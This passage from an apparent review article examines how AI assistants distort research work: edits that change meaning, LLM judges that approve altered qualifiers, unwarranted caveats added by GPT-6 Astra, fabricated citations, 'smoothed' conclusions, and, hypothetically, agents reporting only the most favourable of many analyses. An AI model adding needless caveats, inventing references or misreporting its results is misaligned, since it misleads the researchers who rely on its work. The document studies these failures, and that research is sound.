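Abdulhai and colleagues stress that large shifts occurred even when they asked for minimal edits. But the prompt they list for minimal edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length and leaves the model free to change everything else. The grammar prompt was a fairer test of minimal editing, and its effects were much smaller. With one embedding model, GPT-5 mini's grammar revisions moved essays by about 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for its "minimal" rewrites.

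Grammar revisions also changed essays more when the language model saw the expert's comments. Measured with a second embedding model, the revisions moved essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without comments. With comments, they moved essays about three times as far, by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that receives them with a request to fix the grammar has conflicting indications of what the user wants. Acting on both is a reasonable reading of an underspecified request.

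Small average shifts can still hide serious changes. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's judgement of the cars but kept the conclusion that the country wasn't ready for them, so the argument no longer makes sense. A model that was good at producing polished text would have avoided this contradiction, so it looks more like a mistake than the competent pursuit of a proxy.

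Another essay fits the proxy better. Its author described a car accident that had injured a roommate's friends, set out arguments for and against self-driving cars, and ended by saying they were wary of the cars and wouldn't buy one. In their own revision, the student took a firmer position, arguing that society shouldn't popularise the cars and adding that they would destroy jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft kept the refusal to buy a self-driving car but made nearly the opposite recommendation, supporting continued development and cautious, phased adoption. The model's version is more balanced and would probably please more readers. However, the draft had no clear thesis, so the model had to guess what the student would decide.

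Some edits made essays less balanced. In another essay, a student listed the arguments on both sides before favouring self-driving cars, and GPT-5 mini cut most of the opposing arguments. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the revisions tended to favour the technology, whereas the essays in the money trial drifted towards neutrality. If one proxy is behind both results, it must be broader than "take no side", such as "write what most readers would approve of". The researchers similarly suggest that training on human approval may favour text that convinces most people, because the model has no good way to learn what each user wants. They also call the problem a "capability deficiency", which is a different diagnosis.

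### Peer reviews with different priorities

The same paper examines reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified 21% of the conference's 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI-generated. A language model then picked up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review, using a fixed list.

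The table gives the approximate percentage of reviews that mentioned each point, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Point in the review | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Impact, as a strength | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9 | 4.4 |
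| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 10.7 | 18.2 |

AI-generated reviews gave less weight than human reviews did to clarity, relevance and impact, and more to whether a method could be reproduced, scaled up or applied elsewhere. The gap was widest for lack of clarity. This may be because a confusing paper takes a human reviewer an evening to get through and takes a model almost no time, so the model has less reason to criticise the writing. That difference in reading experience could explain the gap without the model having a wrong goal.

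According to the paper's abstract, scores in AI-generated reviews are a full point higher on average, but the averages in the paper's results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Both reviews in each pair concern the same paper, so paper quality can't explain the gap. It could still come from differences between reviewers, since people who hand their reviews to a model may be more lenient or less expert than those who don't.

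A randomised experiment at another conference, ICML 2026, found no such gap. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied 16,877 submitted papers whose authors accepted some use of language models. They randomly moved 1,686 of them to a policy that banned such use. Under the other policy, reviewers could use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. On a scale from 1 to 6, average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it. Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have narrowed any difference, but the policy did affect behaviour. Pangram classified 52% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37% for the others.

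Using a model to polish a review therefore doesn't seem to change its score. This isn't surprising, because reviewers enter the score separately from the text. The ICLR gap probably comes more from which reviewers delegate the whole review to a model, and what the model does with it, than from editing.

### When "roughly" becomes "exactly"

A single word may matter more to a researcher than tone. If a passage reports that a mineral contains "roughly 1.5 percent water" and the true value is 1.49 percent, an editor who changes "roughly" to "exactly" makes a true statement false. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether language models used as judges would catch such changes.

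In the test, four models judged whether 80 short passages preserved the meaning of the originals. Each passage contained one planted change that altered the meaning, so the right answer was always no. Forty of the changes affected possibility or necessity, such as "may" becoming "will", 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some" becoming "all", and 11 affected precision. In the first condition, nothing else in the passage changed. In the second, a language model (Gemma 4 31B) reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passages with a short checklist that covered several kinds of change, including changes to qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims.

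| Judge | Wrongly approved: planted change only | Wrongly approved: rest reworded | Wrongly approved: rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording raised the rate of wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge approved the bare change in a passage but rejected the reworded version. Some judges identified the change and still approved it. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "often" had become "always", but approved the reworded version and called the same change "minor".

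Kaliutau planted the changes by hand, so these percentages don't measure how often an editing model introduces such changes. Of the 24 reworded passages examined more closely, 20 contained a further shift in meaning, which is the nearest evidence on whether one changed qualifier leads to others. In one passage, an approximate ratio had become exact, and the rewrite also turned a tentative inference elsewhere into a flat statement. But the study included no rewrites of unaltered passages, so the model may introduce these further shifts whether or not a passage contains a planted change.

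The judges seem to have been capable of the task, because a checklist of a few lines nearly eliminated the mistakes of three of the four. "Preserves the meaning" can reasonably refer to the gist of a passage or to every commitment in it, and the checklist made clear which one Kaliutau meant. The checklist may also have made the judges too strict. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which the only change was a harmless one to a heading, and Kaliutau didn't test whether the judges would still approve a good paraphrase.

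If a developer used such a judge to score an assistant's edits during training, the assistant would often get full marks for a fluent rewrite that changed "may" to "will".

### Thirteen markers of voice

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) used more capable models than the essay studies did. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under three prompts. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, one asked only for a rewrite, and one asked for an improvement that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone.

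Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style. When the three models were asked to improve the stories, each marker moved in the same direction for all three. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67% and words became longer and more varied. The plain request for a rewrite had almost the same effect, so the word "improve" didn't cause the changes.

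The request to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. The table shows how uneven the reduction was and includes some extra markers of how narrators present events. The effect size *d* is the average change divided by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

| Feature | Effect of asking for an improvement (*d*) | Reduction when the prompt asked to preserve voice |
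|---|---|---|
| Verbs of action and perception | −0.31 | 97% |
| Abstract nouns | +0.58 | 76% |
| Emotion words | +0.58 | about 55% |
| Word length | +1.50 | about 55% |
| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | 33% |
| Causal words, such as "because" | −0.47 | 17% |
| First-person pronouns | −0.57 | 10–15% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −1.13 | 10–15% |

As van Nuenen points out, the instruction was mostly better at stopping models from adding things than from removing them. It did restore contractions, on average, but it did little to keep models from removing causal words. This is a concern for research writing, where the argument often depends on the word "because".

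The instruction to preserve voice partly backfired for Claude Sonnet. A plain request for improvement made the stories more alike on 78% of a wider set of 58 features, and the request to preserve voice raised this to 95%. In one case, a writer described worrying about a stranger online and writing to them, and Claude added that something inside the narrator had shifted, a line that sounds personal but isn't in the author's voice.

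Whether any of this changed the stories' meaning depends on how one reads the embeddings. Van Nuenen compared each rewrite with its original by cosine similarity,

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u and v are the two texts' lists of numbers. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The averages ranged from 0.84 for Gemini to 0.90 for GPT-5.4, with Claude at 0.85, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the models changed the style and left the content largely intact. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and took the distances it produced as evidence of altered meaning.

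The measure can't establish whether an edit changed the author's meaning. Its values change when a model adds sentences or adopts a more formal style, even if the author's position stays the same. They may hardly change when a model reverses a comparison or drops a "perhaps", because these edits affect only a few words in a long passage. Tracking individual claims, as the next study did, is slower but more informative.

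### Testing what the request contributes

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the possible explanations. The researchers had 12 models, including some of the most capable of autumn 2026, revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT. They counted the qualifications that the original paragraph did not support and tracked whether each original claim survived.

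When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications. When it asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words to paragraphs analysing results, compared with 0.04 per 100 words in the originals. It also retracted at least one claim in about 40% of those paragraphs. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro added almost no unsupported qualifications under the same prompt. In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. It added nearly as many when asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, as it did under the peer-review prompt.

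Current models can polish a paragraph without weakening its claims, so inability is a poor general explanation. It remains plausible for some errors, such as Claude Haiku's contradictory grammar edit. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) also found that a Llama 3.1 model usually followed a writer's intention but sometimes invented changes when a revision had to serve several intentions.

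Underspecified requests could explain many of the other results. A prompt to "improve" or "rewrite" a text doesn't specify which features the author wants to keep. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) suggests that models overcorrect grammar partly because their instructions state a goal without listing the permitted edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why models rewrite nearly correct programs far more than a repair requires, and reports that telling the models to preserve the original code helped.

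An assistant that corrects an overclaim changes what the author wrote, but the change may still serve the author's research objective, even if it is unwelcome. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's edits against the full papers and agreed that 28 of its changes to claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They agreed that the change was warranted for every claim they both considered overstated or contradicted.

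The added qualifications are harder to defend. The students checked 60, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. One paper claimed that one set of summaries simplified its sources more than another, and its readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6 Astra unnecessarily added that the comparison did not establish the claim. The model had been given only the paragraph, which did not include the scores, but it could have left the claim unchanged or requested clarification.

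These redundant caveats fit a proxy goal better than most of the evidence on editing does. GPT-6 Astra can leave them out, yet it added them even in a task that didn't mention review. Given a sheet listing a paper's method and results, it wrote at least one unsupported qualification in every discussion paragraph. A goal such as "write what a critic can't fault" would explain both results. The style changes in van Nuenen's stories also fit a proxy goal, because they appeared without any request to improve the text and partly persisted when the models were asked to preserve the author's voice. The models could have kept the first-person pronouns by copying them.

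If the models' edits share a proxy, it may be resemblance to a well-received text of each kind rather than caution. That would mean caveats in a paper under review, confidence in an abstract and courtesy in a message. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is only a correlation, but it runs in the opposite direction to GPT-6 Astra's edits. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) found that polishing everyday messages removed hostility and rudeness while leaving the topic almost intact. To test for this proxy, a researcher could write pairs of drafts that argue opposite conclusions equally well and ask for the same edit to both. A model that follows the proxy should move both drafts towards the version readers would prefer, instead of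 preserving the difference between them as a model serving the author should.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the training score was at fault. Liao and colleagues had two language models review the revised paragraphs, then cut the unsupported qualifications and had the models review the paragraphs again. The overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's revisions found the more defensive versions harder to read and thought they made the writers sound less certain. If OpenAI trained the model with judges like those two language models, the caveats raised its reward, and the cause is reward misspecification. If the judges were neutral about caveats, the model may have picked up the habit from good papers.

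## Literature synthesis: when a report looks complete and misses the question

Unlike an edit, a literature synthesis can't be checked against an author's draft. The assistant starts with only a short request and a large body of papers, and has to interpret the question, search, select, summarise, cite and conclude. If it pursues a proxy goal at one of these stages, it can do the others well and the report will still miss the question. For example, an assistant that reads the treatment review as a question about adults in general can search, summarise and cite without fault, and still tell the researcher almost nothing about people over 65.

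| Stage | What the researcher needs | Proxy that could replace it | When both lead to the same report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | A plan built around people over 65 and the decision about a trial | Cover the general topic | Most trials enrolled older people |
| Searching | Studies that could change the decision | Find the newest or easiest papers to find | Those papers are also the relevant ones |
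| Selecting | Attention to each study according to its relevance and quality | Keep whatever turns up early and often | The studies agree |
| Summarising | What each trial found, and in whom | State a general finding | The finding holds generally |
| Citing | A source the researcher can check | Supply text in the form of a reference | The model knows the literature well |
| Concluding | How far the evidence settles the question | Give a decisive answer | The evidence is decisive |

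Researchers have measured failures at each of these stages, but they mostly recorded what went wrong and did not determine what goal, if any, caused it.

### Reading the question

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) attributed most failures to the later stages. The team built a benchmark called FINDER, with 100 research tasks and 419 checklist items for marking the reports. The team also sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types, using labels that five language models proposed and human experts helped to check and refine.

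| Type of failure | Share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Unsupported content that looks professional | 18.95% |
| Too little outside information gathered | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Departures from the requested content | 10.73% |
| Misunderstood requirements | 10.55% |
| No check on critical or conflicting information | 8.72% |
| Rigid planning | 5.60% |
| Lack of rigour in the analysis | 4.31% |
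| Six other types combined | 13.75% |

These are shares of failures, so the first row doesn't mean a fifth of reports contained unsupported content. The team concluded that agents understand their tasks well enough but struggle to gather, check and combine evidence. If so, a lack of ability would explain more bad reports than a wrong goal would.

However, FINDER's tasks were unusually easy to understand, because seven experts had lengthened the questions from an earlier benchmark with explicit guidance on matters such as scope, length and format. The researcher in the treatment review gave no such guidance. FINDER therefore tests how well an agent follows a full brief, and gives little evidence of how it fills the gaps in a short one. Even with a full brief, misunderstood requirements and departures from the requested content made up 21% of the failures, and the two tended to occur together.

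The labels also describe what happened without explaining it. Too little searching tended to occur alongside unsupported content. We would expect this combination from an agent that searches badly and has nothing better to write, but also from an agent whose goal is a finished-looking report, since it would have no reason to keep searching once it could write enough to make the report look complete.

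Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the plans and searches that deep research agents made before writing their reports. They split each request into separate requirements and checked whether the agent had acted on each one. Among the five agents whose plans were visible, the share of requirements never acted on ranged from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. Steps that went against the request were much rarer, at 4% or less for every agent.

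So these agents dropped requirements more often than they misread them. One agent, asked about full-time jobs, left "full-time" out of its search plan. Dropping "over 65" from the treatment review would be the same kind of error, and hard to notice because the search would return more trials and the report would look fuller. The percentages are not typical rates, because Zhan and colleagues built their test mainly from tasks on which two other agents had already done badly.

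Agents based on newer models still leave many requirements unmet. In August 2026, *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) tested 12 of them on 203 tasks from working and everyday life, including some on academic literature, and marked their reports against 4,014 criteria written by experts. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, met 63.4% of the criteria by weight but scored below 50% on 41 tasks. The second best scored 56.1%, and the other ten scored below 50%.

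Wang, Jin and colleagues describe three recurring failures but do not say how common each was. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol and another model sometimes replied with a follow-up question instead of doing the research. The test was automated, so nobody could answer, and the run could end without a report. Experts had rewritten the tasks to be self-contained, which suggests that most of the questions were unnecessary.

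This resembles Gopher's redundant questions, and it fits goal misgeneralisation better than most of the evidence on research agents does. In an ordinary conversation, a question takes the user a few seconds to answer and may well improve the agent's response. "Ask when in doubt" and "get the user a useful report" therefore lead to the same behaviour unless no user is present. But if nothing in the agent's instructions indicated that nobody would reply, its mistake came from missing information rather than from a misgeneralised goal.

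### Searching and selecting

The second recurring failure in LifeSearch was using evidence from the wrong period. Some agents, most noticeably Hy4 Preview, relied on current web pages when the request set an earlier cut-off date, so their figures could be accurate but wrong for the task.

Most people who ask for a figure want the latest one. An agent trained on their requests could learn "find the latest figure" instead of "find the figure for the period the user means", and it would do well until someone asked about the past. A search engine that ranked new pages first could cause the same error in an agent with the right goal. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could give the agent both old and new figures, clearly dated and in random order, and see which ones it used.

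Agents that took more steps tended to score higher on LifeSearch, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 agents. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps per task, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. The agents differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that more searching would have helped any one of them. Longer reports also tended to score higher, but less reliably. Hy4 Preview wrote shorter reports than Gemini 3.6 Flash and scored 15 percentage points higher.

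A research assistant can find a relevant study and still not use it. Zhan and colleagues measured which retrieved passages each agent used. The agents relied mostly on what they had found early and used much less of what came later, even when the later material was more relevant. They also favoured points that many passages repeated. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages into clusters and examined the most relevant quarter of those clusters. The agents ignored 84% of the smaller clusters and 74% of the larger ones, although the two were about equally relevant.

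In the treatment review, dozens of studies in younger adults might find that the treatment works, while a single small trial in people over 65 found no benefit. That trial would be a small cluster, and an agent might well reach it late. Following the most repeated finding is sensible when the literature is consistent, so training on settled questions would not discourage it. Zhan and colleagues suggest instead that agents stop attending to new material once their context is full of earlier findings, which would be a capability failure. If an agent could describe the small trial accurately as soon as someone asked about it, that would be evidence against their explanation.

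Some agents open few of the sources they cite. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the records of two models that had each written 65 reports using web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. Each model opened no pages in about two-thirds of its reports. When Luna did not open a page, it worked from the extracts its search tool returned, which were typically about 585 characters long.

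An extract of that length is enough to establish that a paper is on the topic, but it will rarely include the fact that only a handful of the participants were over 65. An agent that relied on the extract would miss information it could have found in one more step, and its report would have just as many citations either way.

### Summarising

When a model summarises a single paper, it can leave out the limits on what the paper found. For example, it might shorten "The treatment reduced falls in 120 patients aged 40 to 60" to "The treatment reduces falls", which is easier to read but seems to apply to everyone.

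In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three such changes. A statement about a specific group can become a generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no number or quantifier. A result in the past tense can move into the present, and a description can become a recommendation. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals.

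For all the models combined, the odds of containing at least one such broad conclusion were about twice as high for summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves. The odds were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

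| Model | Simple request for a summary | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse. But "avoid inaccuracies" doesn't tell a model to keep the study's population or tense, and a model could follow it by checking names and numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were incapable of better summaries. Kaliutau's checklist for judges of edited text worked much better, perhaps because it listed the kinds of change to look for. There is also some evidence that the models could write narrower summaries, since setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

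Human experts did better than the models. The 100 full articles reported clinical studies, and each had an expert-written summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the experts' summaries contained one, about 55% of the models' would have. This comparison included only versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek. The ratio would probably have been lower across all ten models, which included Claude models.

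Peters and Chin-Yee counted every broadening of a claim, whether or not the evidence justified it. That is a fair standard for a summary, where the user has asked what the paper found. It suits a synthesis less well, because the researcher wants to know what the trials imply for people who weren't in them. Changing the tense might do no harm there, but dropping "aged 40 to 60" could badly mislead the researcher.

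*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a reason for the habit. Language models rated generic scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or experts did. When asked how scientists should report findings, ChatGPT-5 preferred generics, which the human respondents clearly disliked. If a developer used a model with that preference to score summaries in training, broader summaries would score higher, and the habit would come from reward misspecification.

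Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them. The closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models is a study by Singha Roy and colleagues, which examines the conclusions of whole reports.

### Citing

Invented references are easier to identify than overbroad summaries, because a paper either exists or doesn't. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references on about 100 topics and checked the 69,557 citations they produced against three scholarly databases. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100, weighting the title at 60% and the authors and year at 20% each, and classed anything below 80 as hallucinated. By this measure, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

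The threshold was so strict that a citation with the right authors and year, but a title only half like the real one, would fall below it with a score of 70. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real papers. Counting every citation in that band as real lowers the range of hallucination rates to 9.3–23.8%. Most of the citations classed as hallucinated were distorted versions of real publications, and only 6% bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication.

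The models were also small or mid-sized and had no search tool, so we shouldn't expect a current deep research agent with database access to fail in the same way or as often.

Naser also sent the models 3,030 prompts that explicitly told them not to cite any papers, and found no formal citations in the responses. Naser takes this as evidence that requests for citations cause the inventions, and that models have no underlying tendency to produce them. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. We still don't know how often they would have cited something if left to choose.

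An invented reference could reflect a lack of knowledge. Suppose a user asks a model without search for eight trials of the treatment in people over 65, and the model's training data contained only three. The model can't list eight real ones, whatever its goal. Naser's results fit this explanation well. Of the citations the models produced from memory, 74% failed the check when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55% when it asked for the most influential papers, which training data mention far more often. The overall rates are lower, seemingly because they include answers in which the models chose from a supplied list. Failure rates were also higher in structural engineering than in artificial intelligence, whose papers are mostly free online.

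The invented references could also reflect a learned format. References have a regular structure, so a model can produce authors, a title, a journal and a year without knowing of any paper they belong to. Good reference lists in the training data were both complete and correct, so "complete the list" and "list papers that exist" would have led to the same output wherever the model knew the literature. When it knows of only three trials, a model pursuing the first goal would add five more entries, while one pursuing the second would stop.

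The two causes often work together. The model doesn't know enough real entries, and the learned form leads it to invent the rest. Which cause matters more depends on whether the model can tell what it remembers from what it is making up. If it can't, it is unable to leave out the false entries, and the failure is one of capability. If it lists only the three real trials once the user says a short list is fine, it could have done so all along. Naser's prompts told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano gave at most about half as many citations as the other models and had the lowest hallucination rates. These two may have resolved the conflict by leaving out doubtful papers.

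Asking a model for citations several times helps to expose invented ones. Citations that appeared in only one of three attempts matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared more than once. Checking whether different models gave the same citation worked even better.

| Number of models that gave the citation | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
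| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

Real papers appear in the training data of many models, whereas each invented paper is more or less a fresh guess. The figures probably overstate how well the method works, though, because the overall rates seem to include answers chosen from supplied lists, where some of the agreement came from models picking real papers off the same list. Models from the same developer also tend to give the same answers, so GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shouldn't count as two independent checks.

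In a literature review, the filter also tends to favour famous papers, because it keeps only those that several models cite. The typical real paper that the models cited had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, when 50 to 100 is normal in these fields. Only one model might cite a small trial in people over 65, for example, and the filter would then discard it. Looking up each reference in a database avoids this problem.

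Invented references have reached the published literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over the failure rate from before language models came into use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. They estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

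The invented references were spread over many papers, few of which had mostly false reference lists. This suggests that authors accepted a mixture of real and invented suggestions without checking them all. Review didn't catch many either. In a set of biology preprints, 85% of the unmatched references remained in the published versions.

Topaz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the trend in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the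 first seven weeks of 2026.

In both studies, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but the totals differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. This is probably partly because Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper would often lack. According to Practical Neurology, they also estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the audit missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could include some real but unindexed sources.

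Neither study can establish why a given reference is false. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, which makes language models a likely cause of much of the rise.

A real reference can be just as misleading if it doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common and harder to detect. In Zhan and colleagues' difficult tests, between 7% and 21% of agents' claims had support somewhere in the retrieved material but not in the source cited. A report on the treatment might cite a real trial in 50-year-olds for a statement about people over 65. The link would work and the title would look right, but the researcher couldn't use the trial to check the claim.

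### Concluding

The last stage draws on all the others and produces the sentence that the researcher is most likely to act on. Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion *smoothed* if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies. A report can be smoothed even if every sentence has a real and relevant source.

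To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report and searched the documents it cited twice, once for evidence supporting a conclusion and once for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A language model then compared the conclusion with all this evidence, sorted by topic, and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

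On the largest of four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are probably too high, because when a person rescored a sample of the conclusions, only 62% of those that the scoring model had given 3 or more got 3 or more again. This overscoring alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between the systems.

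Assistants often joined separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested. In the treatment review, one study might show that the treatment lowers blood pressure in people over 65, and another that lower blood pressure prevents strokes in younger people. The assistant would then conclude that the treatment prevents strokes in people over 65.

Smoothing was more pronounced when the user asked the agent to choose, for example which of two methods looks more promising and why. An agent that picks one and defends it has done what the user asked, so an underspecified request may explain some of these cases. A user who asks "Does the treatment work in people over 65?" similarly invites a yes or a no.

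Caution is not a reliable sign of good judgement either. Zhan and colleagues included 25 questions altered so that no answer could satisfy every condition, and 25 that had an answer. Gemini's agent recognised none of the impossible questions. Salesforce's recognised 80% of them but answered none of the others correctly. An assistant that always reported insufficient evidence would appear to show good judgement when three trials conflict, but not when ten agree, so a tester needs both kinds of question. Smoothing is defined to cover only claims that are too strong, so a model that added needless caveats to everything, as GPT-6 Astra tended to when revising papers, would do well on that measure.

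Singha Roy and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the two-by-two test for telling a wrong goal from other failures. They had two models write reports on 61 questions again, changing two things. In some versions, they gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited and turned off web search. In some, they told it to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

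| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions lowered Luna's rate by 4 percentage points when it worked from web search and by 11 when it had the documents. They lowered Sonnet 5's rate by 17 and 26 points, respectively. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, since a model can't report a limitation described on a page it hasn't opened.

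Even when given every cited document, Sonnet 5 overstated half of its conclusions. A few lines of instruction halved that figure, so the model had the evidence and much of the necessary ability but didn't use them fully until told to. A misgeneralised goal such as "give a clear takeaway" would produce this result. So would a training score that favoured confident reports, or one based on rubrics that mostly reward coverage and rarely penalise overstatement. Only the developer has the training records needed to distinguish these explanations.

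## Research projects: when looking successful replaces finding out

Someone who doubts a literature review can look up the papers it cites, but a user who asks an agent to run a whole study gets a write-up and sees little of the work behind it.

Suppose the researcher in the treatment review obtains the patient data from the three conflicting trials and asks an agent whether the treatment helps people over 65. The agent might run 20 analyses and report only the most favourable. If the treatment does nothing and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The write-up could look the same as one from an agent that planned and ran a single analysis.

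When an experiment works, an assistant trying to find out the answer and one trying to make the study look successful would write the same report. Their reports would differ when the experiment fails or its result is ambiguous, which is also when the user most needs a candid account.

### Answering a different question

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could rediscover human researchers' published findings. They chose 30 studies of how language models behave. For each study, a language model laid out the research as a tree, from the broadest question down to individual experiments. The team picked an experiment behind one of the main results and gave the agent the broader question one level above it, along with the datasets and the measure to use, but withheld the experiment's design and conclusion. One task asked how a model's accuracy depends on where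 the relevant information sits in a long prompt. The published study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

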